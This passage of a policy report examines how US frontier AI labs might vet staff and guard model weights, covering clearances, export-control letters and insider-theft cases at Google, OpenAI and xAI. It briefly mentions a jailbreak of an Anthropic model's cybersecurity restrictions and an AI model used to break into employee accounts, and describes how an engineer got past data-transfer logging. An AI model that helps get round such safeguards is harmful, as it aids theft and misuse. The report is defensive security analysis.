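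The lab could do more by reducing the number of people with access. If it cut the 300 to 100 and kept the same 40 in the subsidiary, the covered share would rise to 40%. More importantly, 200 fewer people would be able to steal the weights. The lab could make this cut without a government contract, and a facility clearance would not require it.

Some security benefits might spread from the subsidiary to the parent. When the two share a site, DCSA can let them use common security services, and the parent might copy the subsidiary's practices. A lab with experienced security staff may also find it easier to protect its commercial systems. But these improvements would depend on the parent's own choices.

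### Which labs have clearances

Outsiders can't easily find out which labs have clearances. The NISPOM rule forbids contractors from using their facility clearances for advertising, and DCSA's register of cleared companies is not public. But contractors may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, so job advertisements are one of the better sources.

OpenAI's *Industrial Security Lead, Washington DC*, an unusually detailed job advertisement that was online in 2026, describes a role helping to build and manage secure facilities for government work, in a program that included Washington and San Francisco. The person hired would help get classified facilities accredited, oversee personnel security, and ensure compliance with the NISPOM rule and the intelligence agencies' standard for secure rooms. Applicants needed an active Top Secret clearance with access to protected intelligence,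 and a polygraph examination. The advertisement is good evidence that OpenAI was building or expanding a classified program, but it does not establish which OpenAI company held a clearance, at what level, or whether any particular room had been approved.

The advertisement repeatedly ties the work to "OpenAI Public Sector". The Department of Defense named OpenAI Public Sector LLC as the recipient when it announced its June 2025 award to OpenAI. Google also has a subsidiary for government business, Google Public Sector. Such subsidiaries can be cleared while their parent companies are excluded, but their existence does not prove that either lab has made this arrangement.

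A model can run on a classified network without its developer holding a facility clearance, because the government or a cleared cloud company can operate it on the developer's behalf. The Department's May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies were meant to put their systems on such networks, but they do not by themselves show that the companies are cleared. The developer needs a clearance if its own employees must see classified information, or if it is the main contractor on a classified contract, even if subcontractors do all the classified work.

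An outsider can learn more from where the cleared jobs are. If only the government sales and support teams advertise for people with clearances, the program probably does not extend to the researchers who train the models. Advertisements for cleared staff to run the main training cluster would suggest a much broader program. An outsider can also check the legal name on a contract notice and any statement about whether training takes place in accredited space. Company statements about "secure facilities" omit the most important fact if they don't specify which systems are inside.

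### Delays and the loss of a sponsor

Clearing a company can take time because investigators have to vet the senior officials and DCSA has to resolve any foreign influence before it grants access. If the lab wants to keep classified material itself, it may also have to build secure rooms and get its computers authorized. Employees can apply for personnel clearances while DCSA is still examining the company, but they cannot see classified information until both they and the company are cleared.

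The government can speed up the clearance process. DCSA can grant a temporary facility clearance while it completes its investigations. An agency can also request a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. Both options could help agencies meet NSPM-11's demand for faster access to frontier models.

Agencies under pressure to move quickly may prefer to buy a model through a contractor that already has a clearance. The contractor can run the classified copy, and the lab can supply the weights without any of its staff seeing classified information. This may protect the government's data well, but it leaves the lab outside the NISPOM rule, with none of the duties a clearance would have brought.

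A lab can lose its clearance even if it protects classified information well. When a company no longer needs access, DCSA can end the clearance after consulting the agencies involved, and the company must return the classified material or dispose of it as instructed. The Anthropic case shows how that need might disappear. According to Mondaq, the appeals court upheld the Department's order against the company and found that it resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The court did not rule on any facility clearance, and another agency could still sponsor a company in that position. But if the Department were a lab's only classified customer, a dispute over how the military may use a model could end the lab's duties to guard against spies, even though its weights would be just as valuable to a thief as before.

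## Vetting the people who handle sensitive models

A facility clearance covers the company, but each employee who will see classified information also needs a personnel clearance. The government grants personnel clearances only for classified work and, with rare exceptions, only to US citizens. Many of the people who can copy a lab's model weights therefore cannot get one. A lab that wants to vet them thoroughly needs another method, and the nuclear industry and export-control rules offer some precedents.

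### How the government clears a person

The lab, as the employer, starts the process. It must decide that an employee needs access to classified information to carry out a classified contract, and then ask DCSA to rule on that person's eligibility. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the lab can submit a request for a new hire only after the candidate has accepted a written job offer in writing.

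The employee fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and any police record. The lab's security officer may check that the form is complete, but may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. So the lab can't use a cleared employee's form to decide whether he should handle its commercial weights. A simpler questionnaire is on the way, and DCSA began using it internally in April 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026), a progress report from the body that leads the government's vetting reforms.

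The depth of the investigation depends on the level of access. Secret access requires a moderate-risk investigation, while Top Secret access, including access to the most sensitive intelligence, requires a high-risk one. Investigators use automated record checks where they can. They may also interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, and some agencies add a polygraph.

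DCSA then compares the results with 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued for the whole government. They cover:

- **Loyalties and ties:** allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, outside activities
- **Conduct:** personal conduct, sexual behavior, criminal conduct
- **Money and health:** financial considerations, alcohol consumption, drug involvement, psychological conditions
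- **Care with information:** handling protected information, use of information technology

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can offset it. For example, a large unpaid debt counts against an applicant, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is paying it off. Adjudicators look at the person's whole record and must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

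If DCSA is inclined to deny a clearance, the contractor's employee gets a written statement of reasons. He can answer it, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and take the judge's decision to an appeal board. Courts have generally declined to review the security judgment itself since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. The lab must cut off the employee's access to classified information as soon as it learns of a denial or suspension, but it may keep him on other work.

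An employee who passes signs a nondisclosure agreement and enters continuous vetting, a system of recurring automated record checks.

### How long a clearance takes

The trade site ClearanceJobs reported the latest averages for contractors' employees, which DCSA presented to an industry advisory committee in 2026.

| Phase | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
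| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much shorter times, 40 days for moderate-risk cases and 60 for high-risk ones, but these cover only the investigation and only the fastest 90% of cases. DCSA's new averages include the slow cases, which matter to a lab because a researcher with relatives and former employers in several countries may well be one of them.

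The change of method also makes the trend hard to judge. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases took 206 days on average in early 2025, against a goal of 114. Comparing that with the new average of 243 days would exaggerate any slowdown. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) did find that the average time for initial Top Secret clearances rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. GAO also found errors in the government's timeliness statistics for 2024, including a calculation error by DCSA, so none of these figures is precise.

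DCSA can grant temporary eligibility while a case is pending, normally for up to a year, if it has found nothing adverse. It can also withdraw that eligibility, and the employee has no right to appeal. Noncitizens can't get temporary eligibility.

### Why a lab cannot clear its whole staff

The main obstacle is the rule that each clearance request must be based on a classified task, which engineers who train only commercial models do not have. A lab also cannot request clearances for its subcontractors' employees. If it keeps its weights in a rented data center, it has to rely on the owner to vet the technicians. Delay is a smaller obstacle. DCSA had more than 152,000 investigations pending in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, so 5,000 requests from one lab would add only about 3%.

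The government is experimenting with looser rules for companies. Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* (2026) describes a Pentagon pilot that sponsors selected firms for facility clearances before they have a classified contract. The pilot does not include clearances for their entire workforces.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for extreme vetting, security clearances, constant monitoring, and research in secure rooms at the leading labs in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. Under current rules, the government could clear all the researchers at these labs only if it gave them classified work. It can't classify the work they already do, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone has produced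 for it. Aschenbrenner's plan would therefore need either a contract that brought frontier research under government control or a new statute.

Later proposals have been more modest. ClearanceJobs describes a provision in an intelligence authorization bill for an "AI Security Playbook" that would cover clearance decisions, protection of model weights, and defenses against insiders. The playbook could recommend clearances for lab staff, but it would not itself make them eligible.

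*Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a national reserve corps of AI experts whom the government would clear in advance and call up in a crisis. Some might work at frontier labs, but the government would choose reservists for their usefulness in an emergency, so they would not necessarily be the people with access to model weights.

### Vetting without access to secrets

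The nuclear industry vets people because of the physical harm they could do, even if they never see a secret document. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing access rule, anyone who wants to enter the protected areas of a power plant without an escort must pass checks on identity, employment, education, credit and character. The plant operator also obtains an FBI criminal record check and a psychological assessment, trains staff to report worrying behavior, and tests for drugs and alcohol at random. The operator itself decides whether to grant access, and foreign nationals can qualify once it has verified their immigration status.

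A lab could copy most of this by treating access to weights like unescorted access to a reactor. The FBI check would be the hardest part to copy, because Congress gave nuclear operators the right to run one by statute.

The Department of Energy's power to require clearances for access to nuclear material would suit model weights even better. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it can require a clearance for access to plutonium and enriched uranium, as well as to secrets about them, because the material itself is dangerous. Congress could pass a similar law for the weights of the most capable models, which would let the government require clearances for the people who handle them without classifying anything.

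The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program adds further checks for people who work with nuclear explosives or with large amounts of weapons-usable material. Participants must already hold a Q clearance, the department's equivalent of Top Secret. Each year they go through a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests and a security review. Managers can take someone off sensitive work immediately over a problem that may be temporary, such as illness or severe stress. A lab could adopt the same practice for people with access to its model weights, and employees would probably accept it more easily than a system in which the only penalty is permanent exclusion.

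Export controls give labs a vetting method that needs no new law. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Companies with foreign engineers manage the risk through technology control plans, which set out who may see what, and under what conditions. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026), the Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

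A lab would have to adapt the plan because its models can generate controlled information on demand. An employee who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of biological weapons might receive controlled information that nobody had stored in a file. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what employees type into internal models and what the models produce. These logs might expose someone collecting dangerous answers, but they would not record a theft of the weights, so the lab would need separate controls for that.

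Finally, a lab can do its own vetting with the help NSPM-11 offers to willing companies. The SL5 Task Force has proposed five tiers of private checks, which show how much vetting a lab might do without the government. The government could also search intelligence records that private investigators can't see. The memorandum lists this kind of help but doesn't specify how it would work, so it is unclear whether the government would give the lab the facts, a recommendation or only a yes or no.

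| System | What the person gets access to | Who decides | Can noncitizens qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel clearance | Classified information | DCSA, for most defense contractors | Rarely, and with limited access |
| Nuclear plant access | Protected areas without an escort | The plant operator | Yes |
| Human Reliability Program | Nuclear explosives or weapons-usable material | The Energy Department | No |
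| Technology control plan | Export-controlled technology | The company, with a government license in some cases | Yes |
| Company vetting with government help | Whatever the company chooses to protect | The company, with government advice | Not settled |

### Sorting a staff of 5,000

Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the damage an employee could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological, chemical or cyber abilities, would undergo a review of their ties to certain countries. The review would cover regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business and financial ties, and any conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Just Security takes these criteria from arms export rules.

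The few people who could move the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous vetting. A lab could adapt the SEAD 4 guidelines for them, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

The hypothetical lab has 5,000 employees, 300 of whom can access the weights of its best model. Another 1,200 use unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests.

| Level of access | Employees | Share of staff | Vetting |
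|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive access | 3,500 | 70% | Immigration status and restricted lists |
| Unreleased models or dangerous-capability tests | 1,200 | 24% | Review of foreign contacts, travel and finances |
| Raw weights or safeguards | 300 | 6% | Questionnaire, review based on SEAD 4, continuous vetting |

The scheme covers the 260 people the lab could not clear. It would also be much cheaper than investigating everyone, because 70% of the staff would need only a quick check.

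These savings depend on the lab keeping its unreleased models away from most employees. If it let all 5,000 use its newest model for everyday programming, 4,700 of them would need at least the review of foreign contacts. The lab would have to limit what the model could do for ordinary users, accept lighter vetting for them, or pay for thousands of reviews. The size of the top group is more stable, because few employees need direct access to the weights, no matter how many use the model.

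### Foreign researchers and the citizenship rule

Permanent residents aren't eligible for a personnel clearance. Under the NISPOM rule, contractors must make every effort to keep noncitizens out of jobs that may involve classified information. In rare cases, DCSA can grant a noncitizen a limited access authorization, but only if the person has unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific contract, no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency approves.

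Even then, the authorization excludes Top Secret information, intelligence, nuclear weapons data, information about secure communications, and anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country. A leading AI researcher might easily have the unusual skill required but still could not work on most intelligence projects.

Naturalized citizens can apply for full clearances, but their foreign ties may complicate the decision. Having parents in China, for instance, could raise a concern under the foreign-influence guideline.

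The citizenship rule matters so much to labs because many of their researchers come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes naturalized Americans and people born in the United States who studied abroad, so the share whom the rule excludes must be lower. The labs do not publish that share.

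Administration officials have considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, even for unclassified work, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security describes. Industry objections kept the ban out of the executive order of June 2, 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a similar restriction on one company.

### The Commerce letter of June 12, 2026

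Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12 about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter's central demand, that Anthropic get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

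Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the directive covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

The foreign staff lost access because the order applied to all foreign persons, but the government's reason for it had little to do with employees. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic believed officials were reacting to a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity tasks, and said the technique had uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find. No published account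 accuses a foreign employee of leaking anything.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a second letter, dated June 26, allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with approved organizations and their foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

Anthropic then announced new filters against cybersecurity misuse and promised the government access to future models before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. None of the measures it described involved vetting staff.

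Lawyers doubt that the Department had the power to do this. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries. The Department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely, without receiving its code or underlying technology, was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the Department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

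The legal objection is weaker for some employees than for customers, because an engineer who works on a model may well see its code and weights, while a customer who sends it questions never receives either. A court could reject the ban on remote use and still let the Department require licenses for foreign engineers with access to controlled source code.

The letter also defined outsiders more narrowly than the clearance rules do, because the export regulations do not count permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons. Suppose that, of the 300 people with access to weights at the invented lab, 210 are citizens, 50 are permanent residents and 40 hold temporary visas. A rule based on clearances would exclude the 90 noncitizens. A letter like Anthropic's would exclude only the 40 visa holders, if the lab applied the legal definition carefully. Just Security's scheme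 would require vetting all 300 and would exclude nobody for nationality alone, though some might still need an export license.

Labs could have difficulty getting licenses for researchers from China. A lab must apply for each person separately and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The arms export rules are stricter, and the policy under them is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs may have to keep some employees out of weapons-related tests but don't need to bar them from frontier models in general.

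### What employment law allows

A lab can't avoid these difficulties by hiring only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring or firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. Workers on temporary visas do not have this protection, although the Civil Rights Act protects them from discrimination based on national origin.

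The immigration law allows an employer to discriminate by citizenship when another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires it. A lab can therefore reserve a job for citizens if the job requires a clearance for work on a classified contract. It can't restrict all its research jobs to citizens just because a single policy would be simpler to run.

Export controls don't justify a citizens-only policy either, since they treat permanent residents like citizens. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case after it had combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work and demanded extra documents from permanent residents.

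The exception for contracts lets the government authorize restrictions that a lab cannot lawfully impose alone. If the Department of Defense required by contract that only citizens handle the weights of the model it was buying, the lab could lawfully enforce that rule for the jobs concerned, but might have to remove some of the engineers who knew the model best.

Reviewing a person's contacts and conduct is legally safer than excluding a nationality, but it still carries some risk. If a lab rejected mostly people born in China, those people could argue that the review was disguised national-origin discrimination. The lab would have a better defense if it applied the same written criteria to everyone with the same access, including citizens.

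California law creates another difficulty for the many labs based there. The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character and background. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A spy who requested a counterintelligence report on himself could learn what investigators knew about him.

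Just Security suggests two remedies. Under NSPM-11, the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the California requirements only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

Either remedy would remove a protection without replacing it. An employee whom DCSA refuses to clear gets a statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing. A lab employee who lost access after a secret recommendation might get neither, and might never learn that the government had confused him with someone else. An independent reviewer with a clearance could examine such cases without showing the file to the employee, but NSPM-11 does not require such a review.

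### Whether broad vetting would cost more than it protects

The argument for broad vetting is that people like the 260 at the hypothetical lab can access the weights without ever having been vetted by the government. Private background checks can confirm degrees and past jobs, but they are unlikely to reveal a relationship that only an intelligence agency knows about. Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs calls personnel vetting "a central line of defense" for advanced AI.

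Investigating applicants is useful because some will already have ties that a lab would want to know about. But an investigation mostly describes a person's past. It won't identify an employee whom a foreign intelligence service recruits two years after he joins, or one who becomes angry enough to steal. That is a good reason to repeat the checks and to reduce the number of people with access.

The main objection to vetting is that it would drive away the researchers the labs depend on. According to Just Security, China is the leading alternative destination for them, and it recruits people through state programs such as Qiming, including some with no previous connection to the country. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the government's standards on past drug use may disqualify or discourage people in Silicon Valley. Even researchers who expected to pass might prefer an employer that didn't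 ask about their relatives, finances and private lives.

The strength of this objection depends on what the researchers would face. CSET's 70% is a rough guide to how much talent a hostile policy could put at risk. It does not measure how many people would resign over a questionnaire, and Just Security gives no figure for that. Just Security's proposal assumes that most would stay if the lab asked intrusive questions only of those with the most sensitive access and judged them as individuals. This seems plausible, since nuclear plants and defense contractors have long found people willing to accept such checks. But their employees usually have fewer offers from abroad than a leading AI researcher does.

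The lack of a vetting system could also drive people away. In June, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's best models within hours, regardless of their tenure or record. If the government had already agreed on a way to vet them, it could have exempted from the start those who had passed. Such an agreement would not bind a future Commerce Secretary but would give him an alternative to locking out all foreign employees.

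Foreign researchers might still distrust a system in which the government helps decide who may work on a model. The same government controls their visas, and it was in open conflict with Anthropic over military use of its models when the letter arrived. A lab could reduce that distrust by making the final decision itself, telling employees which checks the government performs, and moving people who fail to other work instead of dismissing them. It could start by checking the 300 people who can access the weights, and see how many object before extending the checks to the 1,200 who use unreleased models.

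## Insider-threat programs and continuous vetting tested against theft cases

An employee can turn against a lab after passing a background check, so cleared companies must run an insider-threat program, and the government keeps checking the records of the people it has cleared. These safeguards apply to cleared people and classified systems, so they would have done little to stop the known thefts from AI labs, which mostly involved commercial secrets.

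### What an insider-threat program must do

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a cleared company's insider-threat program must gather information the company already has, combine it, and report signs that an insider may be a threat. If an employee has broken several security rules, logged in at odd hours and told his manager about money trouble, three departments may each know one of these facts, and the program is supposed to bring them to one official. The official in charge of the program must involve the facility security officer, unless one person holds both posts.

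The lab must train all cleared employees before they first see classified information and every year after that. The training covers how foreign intelligence services recruit people, which behavior in a colleague should worry them, and how to report it. Staff who run the insider-threat program must also learn the laws on privacy and the use of personal records.

On classified computer systems, the lab must monitor what users do, either with software or by hand, and limit who can read the logs. Users must accept that the results can be used as evidence against them in a criminal case. The NISPOM rule does not require this monitoring on the ordinary network where the lab keeps its commercial weights.

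The lab must report adverse information about a cleared employee to DCSA, even if he has since left. It must also report suspicious contacts, such as a stranger pressing him for secrets, but it may not report rumor or innuendo. Courts have protected contractors from defamation claims over required reports, so a manager has less reason to withhold them.

The rule defines an "insider" narrowly, as a cleared employee with access to any government or company resource, including the company's networks. An engineer without a clearance is not an insider, even if he can copy the lab's best model. Harm to the company's own information counts only if it affects the protection of classified material. A corporate family may run a single program for all its companies. A lab could choose to include its uncleared staff, but the rule does not require this.

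### How continuous vetting works

Once DCSA has enrolled a cleared person, its computers regularly check for new entries about them in criminal, terrorism and financial databases, credit reports, and travel and public records. When a match produces an alert, DCSA staff check whether it concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. If so, they investigate, and adjudicators can withdraw the clearance.

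DCSA announced in October 2021 that it had enrolled all the Defense Department's clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting. Before that, someone with a Secret clearance could go 10 years between investigations. The NISPOM rule still defines continuous vetting as a supplement to periodic reinvestigations, but in practice it has largely replaced them.

The enrollment figure does not show how well the system finds spies. An arrest or an unpaid debt leaves a record that can trigger an alert, but a conversation with a recruiter usually does not. A company founded abroad or a payment into a foreign account may not appear in any American database. The system also does not use the employer's computer logs, so an employee could copy files every night for a year without triggering an alert. It is better at finding people whose troubles might make them vulnerable than at finding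 a theft in progress.

To help fill this gap, cleared people must report their foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. Those with Top Secret clearances must also report foreign business interests. Someone who is stealing has strong reason to leave things out, although DCSA can revoke a clearance over a false report.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best documented from an AI developer because it went to trial. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. The trade secrets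 the department listed did not include model weights.

Google had guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors and software that logged certain data transfers, according to the Justice Department's original indictment. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that Ding allegedly got around the software by copying material into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading those.

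By June 2022, about a month after his first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he visited the company in China late that year and founded his own Chinese company in 2023. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither. They also said he had someone at Google scan his badge while he was in China so he would appear to be at work.

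Google's monitoring caught Ding once, in early December 2023, when it detected a new upload to a personal account, but he explained it away and kept his job. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, according to Newser's *Feds*, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese company. It checked its camera footage, discovered the badge trick, and searched his network history, where it found the earlier uploads. The first was about 19 months old, and Google had not previously looked for this evidence in its records.

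Ding was a permanent resident, so he wasn't eligible for a clearance, and the NISPOM rule's insider-threat program would not have covered him. If he had held a clearance, he would have had to report his trip, and his travel records might have prompted an alert in late 2022. But even a truthful report about the Chinese job would have come after the first upload. A block on sending files of any format to personal accounts could have stopped him at the start, in May 2022.

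A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had also offered no evidence that Ding sent the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China. The case is therefore much better evidence of how an insider can copy files than of what China's government does to obtain them.

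The judge upheld Ding's trade-secret convictions and on September 1 sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge considered this too light. Ding has appealed. A sentence this short may not deter an engineer who hopes to build a company on stolen trade secrets.

### The recorder at OpenAI

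On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of planting it about two days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the criminal complaint alleges that he had no authority to enter the room. He is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

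The OpenAI conference room had no camera when the listening device was installed. Other cameras showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint alleges that he entered the room on October 5 and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag elsewhere in the building and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. Federal agents arrested him on October 9. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

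There may have been earlier signs. Prosecutors say that before September 28, Alfozan used a workplace tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. He used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing cited in a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Reuters also reported that a member of the Saudi royal family had kept in touch with him and tried to hire him for an AI company.

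An alarm for questions about meeting rooms would go off constantly, because nearly all such questions are innocent. An engineer searching for executives' travel plans is more unusual, and a security officer might reasonably have asked him why. The vetting that Just Security recommends might have uncovered the contact with the royal, if Alfozan had answered honestly. The simplest protections were a locked door, a camera and regular searches of the room. Monitoring the movement of weights would have been useless here, because a recorder collects conversations about plans and methods.

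The complaint does not explain what Alfozan meant to do with any recordings, so the case does not establish that a government was behind his actions. Saudi officials have obtained information from technology workers before. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, prosecutors said that two Twitter employees had given Saudi officials private data about users, including dissidents. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022.

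### xAI's suit against a former engineer

In August 2025, xAI filed a civil suit against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models. The company alleged that in late July, a few days before resigning to join OpenAI, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system, and that he had also sold about $7 million of his xAI stock. xAI said it discovered the copying on August 11 during a routine review of its security logs, and that Li then admitted taking files and trying to conceal it.

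If xAI's account is right, its log review took a little over two weeks, compared with 19 months for Google's, but the files had already left. A review on the day Li resigned would also have been too late, though it would have given him less time to use or share them. Continuous vetting would have found little, since selling stock and joining a competitor are both legal and common in the industry. As in Ding's case, a block on copying files to a personal system was the control most likely to prevent the loss.

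### Break-ins by outsiders

Vetting employees does not stop an outsider who breaks in through an honest employee's account. A hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and stole information about GPT-4, according to the Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to all staff.

The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They then reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of the company's code. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

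Another security startup, Cathedral Systems, said in late October that it had hacked into Anthropic and read Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described a smaller loss, saying the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. The companies' statements differ, so it is unclear how much technical information Cathedral obtained.

Monitoring can help against such intruders because someone using a stolen account may behave differently from its owner. The damage also depends on how much the account can access. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly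 reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, that the main repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The company had also tightened security before the 2026 incidents. *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* (Wilkins, July 2025) summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI had added fingerprint checks, limited who could see sensitive projects, and required approval for connections to the outside internet.

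Reuters' sources are anonymous, and former employees may not know about recent improvements. But Hacktron's researchers said they got into the code repository a year after the reported changes, which supports the sources' complaint about it. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure.

### Thefts by people with clearances

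A lab could try to solve these problems by adopting the government's whole system, but thieves have beaten that system too.

Edward Snowden was a contractor's employee with a Top Secret clearance when he copied documents from the NSA in Hawaii and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later said he removed about 1.5 million documents. He was a systems administrator with unusually broad access and could copy large amounts of data without a second person's approval. Officials told Reuters that the NSA had not yet installed its latest anti-leak software at his site. The agency then introduced a two-person rule for administrators after the leak.

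Snowden's case predates both universal continuous vetting and the 2016 requirement that contractors have insider-threat programs. Jack Teixeira's case is a better test of the current system. Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, began sharing classified information on the chat service Discord in 2022. The Defense Department had already enrolled its clearance holders in continuous vetting, but he had no new arrest or debt for the checks to find.

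Teixeira's supervisors saw him taking notes on intelligence in the autumn of 2022 and told him to stop. In early 2023, a colleague again saw him viewing intelligence unrelated to his job. The Air Force inspector general found that some members of the unit knew about his behavior but deliberately didn't report all of it to security officials. A full report could have ended the leak months earlier. Teixeira pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

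Both men had passed thorough background checks, and both had access to far more than their jobs required. The Teixeira case also shows a weakness in training, because employees may recognize a warning sign and still not want to get a colleague into trouble. Google had a similar problem, since at least one person there knew that Ding's badge records were false.

| Case | What the person took or sought | How it came to light | Control most likely to have helped, and when |
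|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Over 2,000 pages on chips and supercomputers | Google learned of his Chinese company after he resigned | Block on uploads to personal accounts, May 2022 |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Conversations in an executive meeting room | Staff found the recorder | Locked room or camera, around September 28, 2026 |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Confidential files about Grok | A routine log review | Block on copying to personal systems, July 2025 |
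| Hacktron and Cathedral, outside intruders | Internal code and messages | The intruders announced it | Limits on what each account can open, at the time of entry |
| Snowden, NSA | About 1.5 million documents | He gave documents to journalists | Second person's approval for bulk copying, before he left in 2013 |
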